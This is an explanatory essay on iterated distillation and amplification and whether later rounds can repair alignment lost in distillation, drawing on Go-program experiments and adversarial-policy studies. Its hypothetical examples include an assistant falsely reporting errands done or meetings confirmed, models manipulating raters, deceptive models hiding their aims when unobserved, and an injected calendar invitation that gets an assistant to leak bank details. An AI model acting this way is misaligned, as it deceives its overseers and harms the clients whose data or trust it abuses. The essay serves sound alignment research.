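# Iterated distillation and amplification: how distillation can erode alignment and whether later amplification can correct it

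## How the training loop works

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that people can neither do nor check unaided. Paul Christiano developed the method, much of it while he was at OpenAI. It alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person works on a problem with the help of many copies of the current AI model. This team makes better decisions than the model would alone, but it is slower and uses more resources. In distillation, training produces a new, fast model that does roughly what the team did. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. A round is one amplification followed by one distillation.

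The distilled model never matches the team exactly. If it is only less skilled, the next amplification may make up the difference. But it may also have picked up an aim that nobody intended, and copies of it then become part of the team that trains its successor. Whether the method is safe to repeat depends on whether that team can notice and repair the damage.

Researchers still discuss the idea. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it among the candidate ways of supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to judge, along with debate between models and AI-written critiques. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a very similar goal, called "amplified oversight", which is a training signal as good as one from a human who understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. But Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based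 approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, doubts that any of the IDA algorithms would work very well, while wanting to keep Christiano's picture of an AI that acts only as its supervisor would approve.

### The trade-off behind the proposal

Suppose a developer wants to train a good personal assistant. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018), a short outline of Christiano's scheme, arranges the training methods along a spectrum. At one end is broad reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives a sparse reward based on how satisfied people are with the eventual results, and the learner is free to find whatever behaviour earns the most. This can produce strategies no human would have thought of. But nobody can write down everything people care about, so the learner optimises a proxy, and the behaviour that scores best on an almost correct proxy may still be disastrous.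 *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of satisfaction ratings, which track long-term benefit well enough until a system maximises them and starts manipulating users into giving high scores.

At the other end, the developer trains the learner to mimic an expert, or rewards each step according to how reasonable a person finds it. Cotra claims only that a system is less likely to go wrong if it stays within the range of known human behaviour. Such a system also stays near human ability, so it doesn't help with the tasks that Christiano and colleagues call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these jobs or judge someone else's attempt, and waiting ten years to see the results gives a very slow training signal.

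IDA tries to gain ability by having many copies of a model work together. Each new model learns only to do what its overseer (whoever supplies the training signal) can already do, and ability grows because the overseer becomes more capable.

The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network quickly predicts good moves, and a slower search uses those predictions to look further ahead and choose better moves. Training then pulls the network towards the moves the search chose, so the next search starts from better predictions. In Cotra's terms, the search amplifies the network and the network distils the search. The analogy is limited because the search in a Go program works towards an external score, whereas the objective in IDA, as Christiano and colleagues stress, is only implicit in how a person breaks up questions and combines the answers.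 IDA therefore has no equivalent of lost games to expose a model's bad habit, and only the next team can catch it.

### From H to A[1]

Cotra explains the procedure using the example of a personal assistant. A human overseer, H, first trains a model, A[0], by a narrow method such as imitation, so that it writes emails and arranges meetings as H would. A[0] has no new abilities, but it is fast, and H can run many copies at once. So H does the assistant's job with copies of A[0] as helpers. One looks for a time for the client's recurring team meetings, another decides what to order for the client's lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. This arrangement, including aids such as external memory, is called Amplify(H, A[0]).

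In the next round this team takes over from H alone as overseer, and narrow training produces A[1], a single fast model that approximates the team. H then works with copies of A[1], and Amplify(H, A[1]) oversees the training of A[2]. Stripped to its skeleton, the loop is four lines of pseudocode:

```
def IDA(H):
    A <- random initialization
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

H is the same human in every round, and only the helpers change. The notation has confused some readers on this point, including a commenter under Cotra's post who proposed a correction in which the team replaces H from round to round. The starting model is random and therefore useless as a helper, so H ignores it in the first round. Amplify(H, A) then amounts to H working alone, and the first distillation copies H.

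Another comment there illustrates how quickly the number of imitated people grows. In its example, A[0] provides no help, and each team consists of H and two copies of the current model. A[1] then imitates one person. A[2] imitates a person with two one-person helpers, three people in all, and A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that if each model imitates its team perfectly, this process leads to a massive tree of humans consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Reaching HCH would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so every model trained in practice falls short of it.

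*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (Nguyen, 2020) describes amplification as raising a system's ability from X to X + a, and distillation as lowering it to X + a − d. A round is worth running only if amplification adds more ability than distillation loses (a > d). This condition concerns only ability, so meeting it doesn't ensure that amplification restores whatever alignment distillation loses. Cotra's outline instead lists as a requirement that both steps preserve alignment.

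The example simplifies in two ways. Cotra assumes that A[0] reaches nearly human level, which one commenter under her post, citing a discussion with Christiano, calls misleading. According to a comment under Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019), the first distilled model would be superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others, and not "basically human" in any sense. H could not then anticipate the first helpers' mistakes by introspection, as if they were junior versions of H. The rounds, though convenient for argument, are also less distinct than the notation suggests. In his notes on part of Nguyen's draft, Christiano remarked that iteration should happen in parallel with ordinary training and take exactly as long.

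### Alignment, capability and corrigibility

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with H when it is trying to do what H wants it to do. This definition concerns motive, so an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Capability is how well a system achieves whatever it is trying to do. If the assistant learns that H prefers oranges and where to buy good ones, it becomes more capable but no more aligned.

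An alignment error is a way in which a distilled model acts, or is disposed to act, that its overseer would reject if they fully understood what the model did and why. Suppose the overseer, H, asks an assistant to buy oranges. If the assistant brought apples by mistake, H would recognize an honest error on full understanding. But H would reject the assistant's behavior if it never went to the shop and claimed the oranges had sold out because this got the same thanks as doing the errand. H ends up without oranges in both cases, so an overseer who sees only outcomes can't tell a failure of skill from a failure of alignment. A model that would lie only when H is on holiday has an alignment error even when H is not on holiday, because the disposition to lie is already there.

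Corrigibility is the disposition to keep the overseer informed, accept correction and ask when unsure. An assistant that calls from the shop to ask which fruit H wants, and comes home when H says so, is corrigible even if it knows little about fruit. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word very broadly, for an AI that helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises and stay in effective control. Such a system switches off when the overseer presses the button because that is what the overseer prefers. Corrigibility is the property Christiano most hopes each round will pass on to the next.

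An AI can be aligned without being corrigible. Nguyen quotes Christiano's example of an AI that effectively optimises someone's long-term values but takes power away from that person in the short term, so that it can do so faster and more safely. Christiano would call this AI aligned but not corrigible. He apparently also used to think that corrigibility implies alignment, but in his notes on Nguyen's draft he says he no longer does. He still thinks that an aligned agent will try to be corrigible if its overseer wants it to be, that it will probably succeed if corrigibility is easy, and that corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome.

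These definitions deliberately leave a lot out. Christiano writes in his notes that IDA aims to prevent intentional catastrophic actions and is not really meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes. "What H wants" is also ambiguous. On Dai's reading it usually means what H would want after long reflection with good help, and in a real product the wants would come from the developer and perhaps government agencies as well as the user. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, because there is no settled account of what it means for a machine-learning system to "try" to do something. He rejects the idea that a model is trying to do whatever its training rewarded, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans don't generally aim at that.

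### Distilling by imitation or by reward

The distillation step can use either of two quite different procedures. In distillation by imitation, the team produces answers and training adjusts the new model until its answers match. Hubinger calls this imitative amplification. In distillation by reward, the new model produces the answers, the team grades them, and training strengthens whatever earned high grades. If the task is to assess plans for a city's transit system, an imitating model learns to write the assessment the team would have written, while a rewarded model writes its own assessment and the team grades it.

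Summaries of IDA often describe imitation, but Dai warns that Christiano and others working on it usually have reinforcement learning in mind. Christiano told Nguyen that he prefers maximising the overseer's approval, where the overseer is the team of human and AI, because an unaided human "won't be able to understand what the AI is doing at all".

Training by reward rewards a model for any answer the team overrates, so the model can gain by exploiting weaknesses in the team's judgement. Training by imitation doesn't create this incentive, because the only target is what the team itself does. Cotra claims only that imitation reduces the risk. A commenter under her post goes further and concludes that the imitation version is safe and the reward version unsafe. The worry about reward seems right, but the conclusion about imitation is too strong.

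Cotra's own variety of reward training is narrow: a dense signal, step by step, for how reasonable each choice looks. Another commenter asked whether a learner might then engineer situations in which some action looks especially reasonable, like a villain who creates a public threat in order to defeat it in front of a crowd. A reply suggested rewarding each step by the change in value, V(s₁) − V(s₀), where V is a person's intuitive rating of how good a situation seems. But these changes telescope. Over T steps they add up to

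V(s_T) − V(s₀),

so a learner that maximises the total is once again maximising how good the final situation looks to a person, which is the objective that narrow training exists to avoid. The defence was that this is acceptable over short time horizons, where the overseer can follow the actions and need not infer their quality from visible consequences. The safety of distillation by reward therefore leans heavily on how much of the model's behaviour the team really understands.

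### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on small, artificial problems. They write X for the learner and Amplify^H(X) for the team. The learner was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and its job was to answer questions about a large body of facts, such as a list of all the edges in a graph. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. H answered sampled questions with X's help. H posed a subquestion, X answered it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H gave a final answer. The system stored the whole transcript.
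2. A second model, H′, learned from the transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ stood in for H and, together with X, answered a much larger number of questions.
4. X learned by ordinary supervised learning to give those answers directly, in one go.

H′ saves labour because it has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, which takes far less data than learning the whole task. X starts by answering at random, then learns to copy H's answers to the few questions H can settle alone. H and X together can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too. As this cycle repeats, the answers X is trained to copy keep changing.

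In these experiments, the researchers replaced the human, H, with a hard-coded algorithm for splitting each type of question. The last column gives the number of calls to this algorithm that training required.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k applications of a permutation? | Do half the applications, then the other half, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
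| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a chain of definitions? | Look up the definition of x, evaluate the two variables in it, combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all six-bit strings that fit a pattern? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a directed graph? | Ask for the first vertex on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
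| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that vertex's label | 20,000 |

Amplification was compared with a model trained on correct answers to the same tasks. It solved all five with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice the computation per question. It received no correct examples, only the thousands of calls in the table, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language announcement of the work, says the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, and the method did so on these tasks.

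In the detailed results for permutation powering, X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team's accuracy at each level was in turn slightly lower than X's at the level below, because the team needed several correct answers from X to get one of its own. Distillation also preserved only the team's answers, not the way it decomposed the questions. Christiano and colleagues expect that a trained model generally won't solve problems the way the team does, so a team that understands its own steps may still not understand the model's.

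The set-up lets H catch some of X's mistakes. In the shortest-path task, X proposes the first vertex and H checks that an edge leads there. If none does, H returns a question mark instead of a distance. X cannot corrupt this check, because H always gets the true answer to certain elementary questions, such as whether two vertices share an edge, directly from the data.

These experiments test only capability. Every question had one correct answer, fixed by the graph or the permutation, so X could fail only by getting it wrong. H was hard-coded, so it had no wishes beyond the correct answer and X could not win its approval by flattery. A wrong distance between two vertices doesn't show whether X was trying to find the right one. In the paper's example of a realistic task, comparing two designs for a transit system, the person who combines the subanswers has to weigh costs against benefits and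 decide which risks are tolerable. The hope is that X will learn those value judgements along with the skill. The five tasks contain no such judgements, so they can't show whether any would survive distillation. The experiments also didn't try distillation by reward, which the paper suggests many important applications would use.

They also assumed that someone can split the task. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) considers human decomposition hard to scale to complex tasks and proposes training a stronger model to do the splitting. In IDA, though, the goal is conveyed by how the person splits tasks and recombines the answers, so a model that takes over the splitting also takes over part of the training signal. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a 2026 experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but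 failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but left out whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. An overseer who checks a newly distilled model for alignment errors has to answer that kind of question.

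## Must every step preserve alignment, or can losses be repaired?

Cotra's outline lists three properties that seem necessary for IDA to work, though probably not sufficient:

1. Distillation preserves alignment. Given an aligned overseer, training can produce a much faster model that behaves as the overseer would have, without adding misaligned optimisation or losing important parts of what the overseer values.
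2. Amplification preserves alignment. Given an aligned model, there is some way of calling it many times that reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimisation.
3. Some human experts can amplify without limit. Above a certain threshold of general ability, a person with equally intelligent assistants and unlimited memory and time can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and at least some experts are above the threshold.

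The two alignment properties form an induction. H is the standard of alignment, so a model distilled from H is aligned. A team of H and copies of that model is then aligned, so the next model is too, and this continues for any number of rounds. Like any induction, it holds only up to the first step that fails. If A[1] comes out of training with a single alignment error, the amplification property doesn't apply to it, because that property requires "an aligned agent". The argument then supports no conclusion about A[2].

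Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, asks for less. The argument starts from the Go program AlphaGo Zero and has five premises:

1. A Go program's alignment is distinct from its capability. An aligned program is one best modelled as trying to win, even if it usually loses. A misaligned program may be very good at steering games towards positions with some other property.
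2. In AlphaGo Zero, tree search raises both. It looks further ahead, and it also corrects the values of positions that the network has misjudged.
3. Retraining the network lowers both, because the network only approximates the results of the search.
4. AlphaGo Zero works, so the search must add more of each than retraining takes away.
5. IDA has the same structure. Amplification adds capability through extra computation and alignment through the human overseer, and distillation loses some of both.

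Mennen concludes that distillation in IDA can lose some alignment, which may be unavoidable, as long as the next amplification corrects any alignment problems that distillation causes.

Mennen's list requires less of distillation than Cotra's but more of amplification. The team has to reach sound decisions using a model that is already flawed, whereas on Cotra's list it starts with a sound model and only has to avoid making it worse.

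The conclusion also doesn't follow from the fourth premise. The premise is that search adds more alignment in total than retraining removes, but the conclusion is about every single problem. A loop could gain alignment overall in each round while one error stayed in the network throughout, and AlphaGo Zero would look just as successful if this had happened to it.

Even if every amplification repaired the previous distillation, the last distillation would have no amplification after it to repair its errors. AlphaGo Zero plays with its search running, so the search can make up for whatever the final retraining lost. An IDA assistant, however, is supposed to run as the distilled model alone. Cotra expects it to cost about as much to run as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, because it too is a learned model. People would be using a model that still had the final round's errors, unless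 the developer deployed the slower team instead.

### How AlphaGo Zero corrects a misjudged position

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which uses a single neural network. Given a board position s, the network outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win, where +1 is a certain win for the player to move and −1 a certain loss.

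To choose a move, the program runs about 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the network's values for the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus that is larger for moves with a higher probability in p, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often. When a simulation reaches a position the search hasn't evaluated, the network evaluates it once and the search adds the result to the averages for the moves along the path. At the end, the program converts the number of times it tried each move into probabilities, π, and picks its move from those.

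The program plays whole games against itself like this, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win the game and −1 if that player lost. The first term moves v towards the actual result, the second moves p towards the search's choices, and the third only keeps the network's weights θ small. So the program learns both from the search, which the second term distils, and from game results, which are determined by the rules of Go.

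An example with made-up numbers shows what each teacher can correct. Suppose Black has a move that leads to position B. Black is in fact lost there, but the network gives B a value of +0.8 for Black. The first simulation to reach B raises the average for that move, so later simulations follow it more often. The search is now heading for the network's mistake, which is the danger in Mennen's case. But each further simulation goes past B to the positions that come after it. If the network values those correctly, at −0.6 for Black, then after nine of them the average is

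(0.8 − 9 × 0.6) / 10 = −0.46,

and the search turns to other moves. Training then lowers the probability p of the move to B. If Black plays to B anyway and loses, the first term of the loss is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, and training pushes the value of B down directly.

Suppose the network also gives +0.8 to the positions that follow B. The average stays at +0.8 until a simulation gets far enough to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly. If none does, only the result of the game can correct the error. But in self-play, White uses the same network. If White misses the winning reply because of the same error, Black wins, z is +1, and training reinforces the error. The second premise of Mennen's argument therefore holds for mistakes that show up in a later position the network evaluates correctly, or that the opponent punishes, but not for mistakes that both players share and that lie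 too deep for the search.

Silver and colleagues measured how much capability the network loses by comparison with the search. After 40 days of training, the program scored 5,185 on the Elo scale with five seconds of search per move. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, scored 3,055. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning 75% of games, or odds of three to one, and the odds triple with each further 200 points. A gap of 2,130 points therefore means odds of more than 100,000 to one. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which scored 3,144.

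The gap probably overstates what one round of training loses. In the three-day training run that Silver and colleagues describe in most detail, the search took only about 0.4 seconds per move, so the network was copying a weaker player than the one with five seconds. The loss is still very large, but it did no lasting harm because the next search, starting from the weaker network, more than made up the difference. The program improved smoothly during the run, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

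So this kind of loop can repair very large losses of capability. The ratings don't measure how much of the gap is loss of alignment in Mennen's sense, because Elo is calculated only from wins and losses.

### What takes the place of the final score

Christiano made the comparison with Go himself in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). He wrote that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, which a commenter attributed to the usual danger of maximising an imperfect proxy. Christiano suggested letting the model think for longer instead. If a model already "wants" to be aligned in some sense, more thinking might make it both smarter and more aligned. This is close to the fifth premise above, but it was a hope about IDA that AlphaGo Zero had not demonstrated.

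Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who doubts that IDA can work, instead attributes a Go program's alignment to the exact win-or-lose rule at the end of its search. To show what could happen without such a rule, he describes a recurrent network, one that repeatedly updates an internal state, which plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 updates. The developer then starts the original network from that state, runs it for another 200 updates, and trains a network to jump to the result. The original was trying to win at Go, but in his view that doesn't guarantee that the compressed and extended version will be a better player with the same goal.

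Yudkowsky thinks it won't. By assumption, the network doesn't keep improving forever as it runs, and nothing outside it measures whether its moves are getting better or worse. The only guide is whatever evaluation the network's own updates settle on. He concludes that this kind of amplification works only to the extent that the thing being amplified can already become very smart if it runs for long enough.

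Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long. He didn't regard this as a strong objection, because he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time. The main disagreement is whether human deliberation does converge on good answers. If it does, H doesn't need a final score, but if it drifts, IDA has no way to correct it.

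Charlie Steiner commented under Christiano's essay that somebody eventually wins in Go, which stops the network's predictions from departing from reality altogether. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter suggested that IDA is grounded too, because people at the bottom of the tree answer without helpers. Steiner replied that this is true when collecting training data. But a simulated consultation between H and copies of the model has no equivalent of the winner that even a simulated game between two players making random moves produces.

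In IDA, then, the rule has to be replaced by a person's judgement and any facts the person can look up independently of the model. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, H could check some of the model's claims against the graph itself. In many real tasks, H can check less. Suppose a distilled assistant has picked up the habit of reporting that everyone has confirmed a meeting when it has asked nobody. H asks one copy to arrange the meeting and another to check the arrangement. Both copies have the habit, so both report that everyone is coming, and H discovers the error only when nobody arrives. AlphaGo Zero's training always includes a check on the outcome, because every game ends and the rules determine who won. In IDA, somebody has to check the outcome before the next model learns from the team's answer.

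### Errors that survived an exact rule

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether enough rounds of search and retraining remove every serious mistake when the rule is exact. It attacked a version of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, that had been trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days. Much like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learns by training a network to predict the choices of its own tree search and the winners of its games against itself.

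The researchers trained an adversary program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and used it during search to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers gave KataGo a hard-coded rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

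So they trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This one exploits a different weakness by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary doesn't play Go well, and human amateurs beat it.

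Several of the same researchers then tested three possible fixes in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024): retraining on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. The table gives win rates for the ring attack and its variants in both studies. A visit is one simulation of KataGo's search, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

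| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
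| KataGo, May 2023, retrained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained further | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained further | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

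The first four rows show the effect of more search, which is the Go equivalent of giving H more copies of the same model to consult. With more search, KataGo evaluates the decisive positions more accurately and the adversary wins less often. But the adversary still won 72% of the time against ten million visits per move, though over only 50 games. That much search takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. As in the second version of the example above, search can average over thousands of positions and still be wrong if the network makes the same error in evaluating nearly all of them.

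Retraining worked better against any particular adversary. From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits with a slight variation on the same attack. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later versions and also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but another ring attack beat the May 2024 version.

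The nine-round experiment is the closest thing in Go to a loop designed for repair. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. With a modest amount of search, KataGo usually learned to beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after using only about a quarter of the computation that had gone into the program it was attacking. All nine adversaries used rings, but details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it varied. To a human player, these differences are subtle and make the attack no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to counter each variant without learning the general idea.

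A program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, also lost to rings, so the usual convolutional design isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and habits may never explore the positions that would expose its weaknesses. They can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. The self-play explanation fits KataGo's history. The program had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised and analysed games with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of search and retraining hadn't removed them, and retraining began to do so only after someone outside the loop had supplied examples.

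KataGo became far stronger than any human through repeated search and retraining, so on balance its search repaired more than its distillation lost. But the ring error survived, so this overall gain doesn't close the gap in Mennen's argument, which requires the next amplification to correct every problem.

KataGo's misjudgment of a ring of stones seems to be a failure of skill, not of alignment as Christiano defines it, because KataGo is still best described as trying to win. But the misjudged positions in Mennen's account of AlphaGo Zero are errors of the same type. AlphaGo Zero is therefore evidence that amplification repairs misalignment only if such errors count as small misalignments, in which case KataGo's misjudgment of rings is a misalignment that search failed to repair.

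The same pattern appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the success rate of a known attack from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker then found another weak point. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the same cycle in machine learning more widely, where defences counter specific attacks but usually offer little resistance to other kinds.

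The Go results give some grounds for optimism, because the defences made attacks harder. When Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the program produced by the nine rounds, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, and that the main obstacle is the computation needed to find them, since the attacking half of their experiment used 18 times as much as the defending half. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to find situations in which a game-playing program fails, without training an adversary. Training against a varied population of opponents might also expose errors that self-play misses.

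IDA would need an adversary that brings errors to the team's attention before they matter. Distillation by reward creates an adversary, but a less useful one. It trains the model against the team's grading, much as the researchers trained their adversary against a fixed KataGo. KataGo's developer learned of the ring attack because the program lost games, but a model that had discovered which answers the team overrates would get high grades, which wouldn't alert the team to the error.

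## What a distilled model can lose

Distillation by imitation reduces the average training error, which is how far the model's answers differ from the team's on the training questions. When this average is low, the model usually does what the team does on similar questions. But it can still have several kinds of alignment error, and each needs a different check.

### Four kinds of alignment error

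Suppose the assistant A[1], distilled from H and copies of A[0], sometimes reports that a guest has confirmed a meeting when it never asked the guest. It does this one time in a thousand, for no reason anyone can find in the request. Average training error includes random lapses like this, because they occur at the same rate among the training questions as elsewhere. But the average may give an invented confirmation no more weight than a clumsy greeting, and a small sample may contain no lapses. The chance that 1,000 test questions contain none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and with 3,000 questions it is still 5%.

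How much this matters depends on the task. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where the goal is to avoid the worst failures. Ordering lunch is low-stakes, while work that involves access to a client's bank account is high-stakes.

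Distillation can also lose fine points of H's judgement. When H balances the client's budget, H cancels unused subscriptions but keeps a small monthly payment to the client's brother, because the client would want to decide about that. The distilled assistant cancels the payment too. If it had no information about who received the money, the mistake comes from missing information. If it had that information but gave it no weight, the mistake is an alignment error, because the assistant has lost something H cares about.

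Average training error reflects this loss only if the training data include such payments and the scoring detects the difference. If one budget in 500 includes such a payment, and each budget has 40 lines, the error affects one line in 20,000. A developer who sees only the average can't distinguish it from harmless differences in wording. Consulting more copies of the model doesn't help either, because the error is systematic rather than random.

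A model may also misbehave on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose every email in training came from the client's colleagues and suppliers. After release, the assistant receives an oddly formatted calendar invitation with a note asking it to forward the client's bank details to the organiser, and it does so. Average training error doesn't measure this risk, because inputs that never occur in training don't count toward the average. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers it particularly concerning when an advanced system performs well in training but its behaviour is highly "unacceptable" on some input in deployment.

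More data helps less than one might hope. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that however long a learner has observed the world, some fairly simple event it has never seen will still occur. The simplest such event gets more complex over time, but extraordinarily slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

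Finally, an assistant may do everything H would do, but for a different reason. H reads every report in training, so an assistant that aims to keep the client informed would act the same way on every training question as one that aims to give H nothing to object to. Training therefore provides no basis for favouring either aim, and an assistant that learns the second can have an average training error of exactly zero. The difference appears only when the assistant makes a mistake that H has no way of finding, which it would report if it aimed to keep the client informed but not if it aimed to give H nothing to object to.

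Hubinger classes this as a failure of inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether people would like a model that pursued the training objective, and inner alignment is about whether training produces such a model. An assistant that goes wrong on a strange invitation may be behaving arbitrarily, but one with a different aim remains competent, and it can go wrong on ordinary requests if it sees signs that H isn't watching. Hubinger adds that a deceptive model might start trying to hide its deception, which would make the overseer's job much harder. A hidden error is an alignment error that the next round's team can't detect. Any of the four kinds of error could be hidden, but a different aim is the most likely to be, because the model may use its skill to hide it.

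### How close a copy has to be

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this problem in the same exchange as the Go example in the previous section. To Yudkowsky, the most interesting part of the proposal is that an exact imitation of a person has exactly that person's alignment. If the person is trustworthy, the copy is too, whereas a model merely rewarded for getting the person's approval may not be. But no copy will be exact, so he asks how quickly this guarantee weakens as the copy becomes less accurate.

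Yudkowsky's answer depends on how one measures closeness. If a developer knew for certain that the model differed from Christiano only in being five IQ points less clever, Yudkowsky thinks the guarantee would still be pretty good, since a slightly slower Christiano wouldn't hide malicious functions in the programs he writes. If closeness means that a human judge can't tell the model from a human, it gives no protection against harms that a human can't detect, and a capable model could do a great many of those. If closeness means a small numerical distance between outputs, he expects the guarantee to disappear quickly too, because a clever adversary can choose which small changes to make.

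Training doesn't offer the developer "slightly less clever" as an option. It reduces a statistical distance, often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and Q over possible actions a is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)].

The order of P and Q makes a big difference. Suppose that the team never forwards the client's bank details in reply to a certain kind of message, and the model forwards them with probability 0.001. Then

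KL(team‖model) = log(1 / 0.999) ≈ 0.001,

while KL(model‖team) is infinite, because the model sometimes does a thing to which the team gives probability zero. Imitation training reduces KL(team‖model). As Cohen and colleagues point out, a small value of that is typically all one can expect from an imitator, and it puts no limit on KL(model‖team). By the measure that training uses, the model is an excellent copy, and it still gives away bank details one time in a thousand.

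Yudkowsky also worked out how little evidence an average would provide against a model that misbehaves deliberately and rarely. He imagined testing powerful predictors against real people and dropping those that predict badly. Suppose a large team exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor needs to corrupt only a billion of them. It can do so by moving about a millionth of its probability away from what people would write, so each test counts against it by only about one part in a million. After a million tests, the odds against it are less than 3 to 1. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes seven million tests, each of which requires a person to think for a day. Christiano guessed that, under plausible assumptions, better mathematics would reduce this to a fixed number of tests for each bad predictor. By then, though, he had other reasons to be pessimistic about training large groups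 of predictors in this way.

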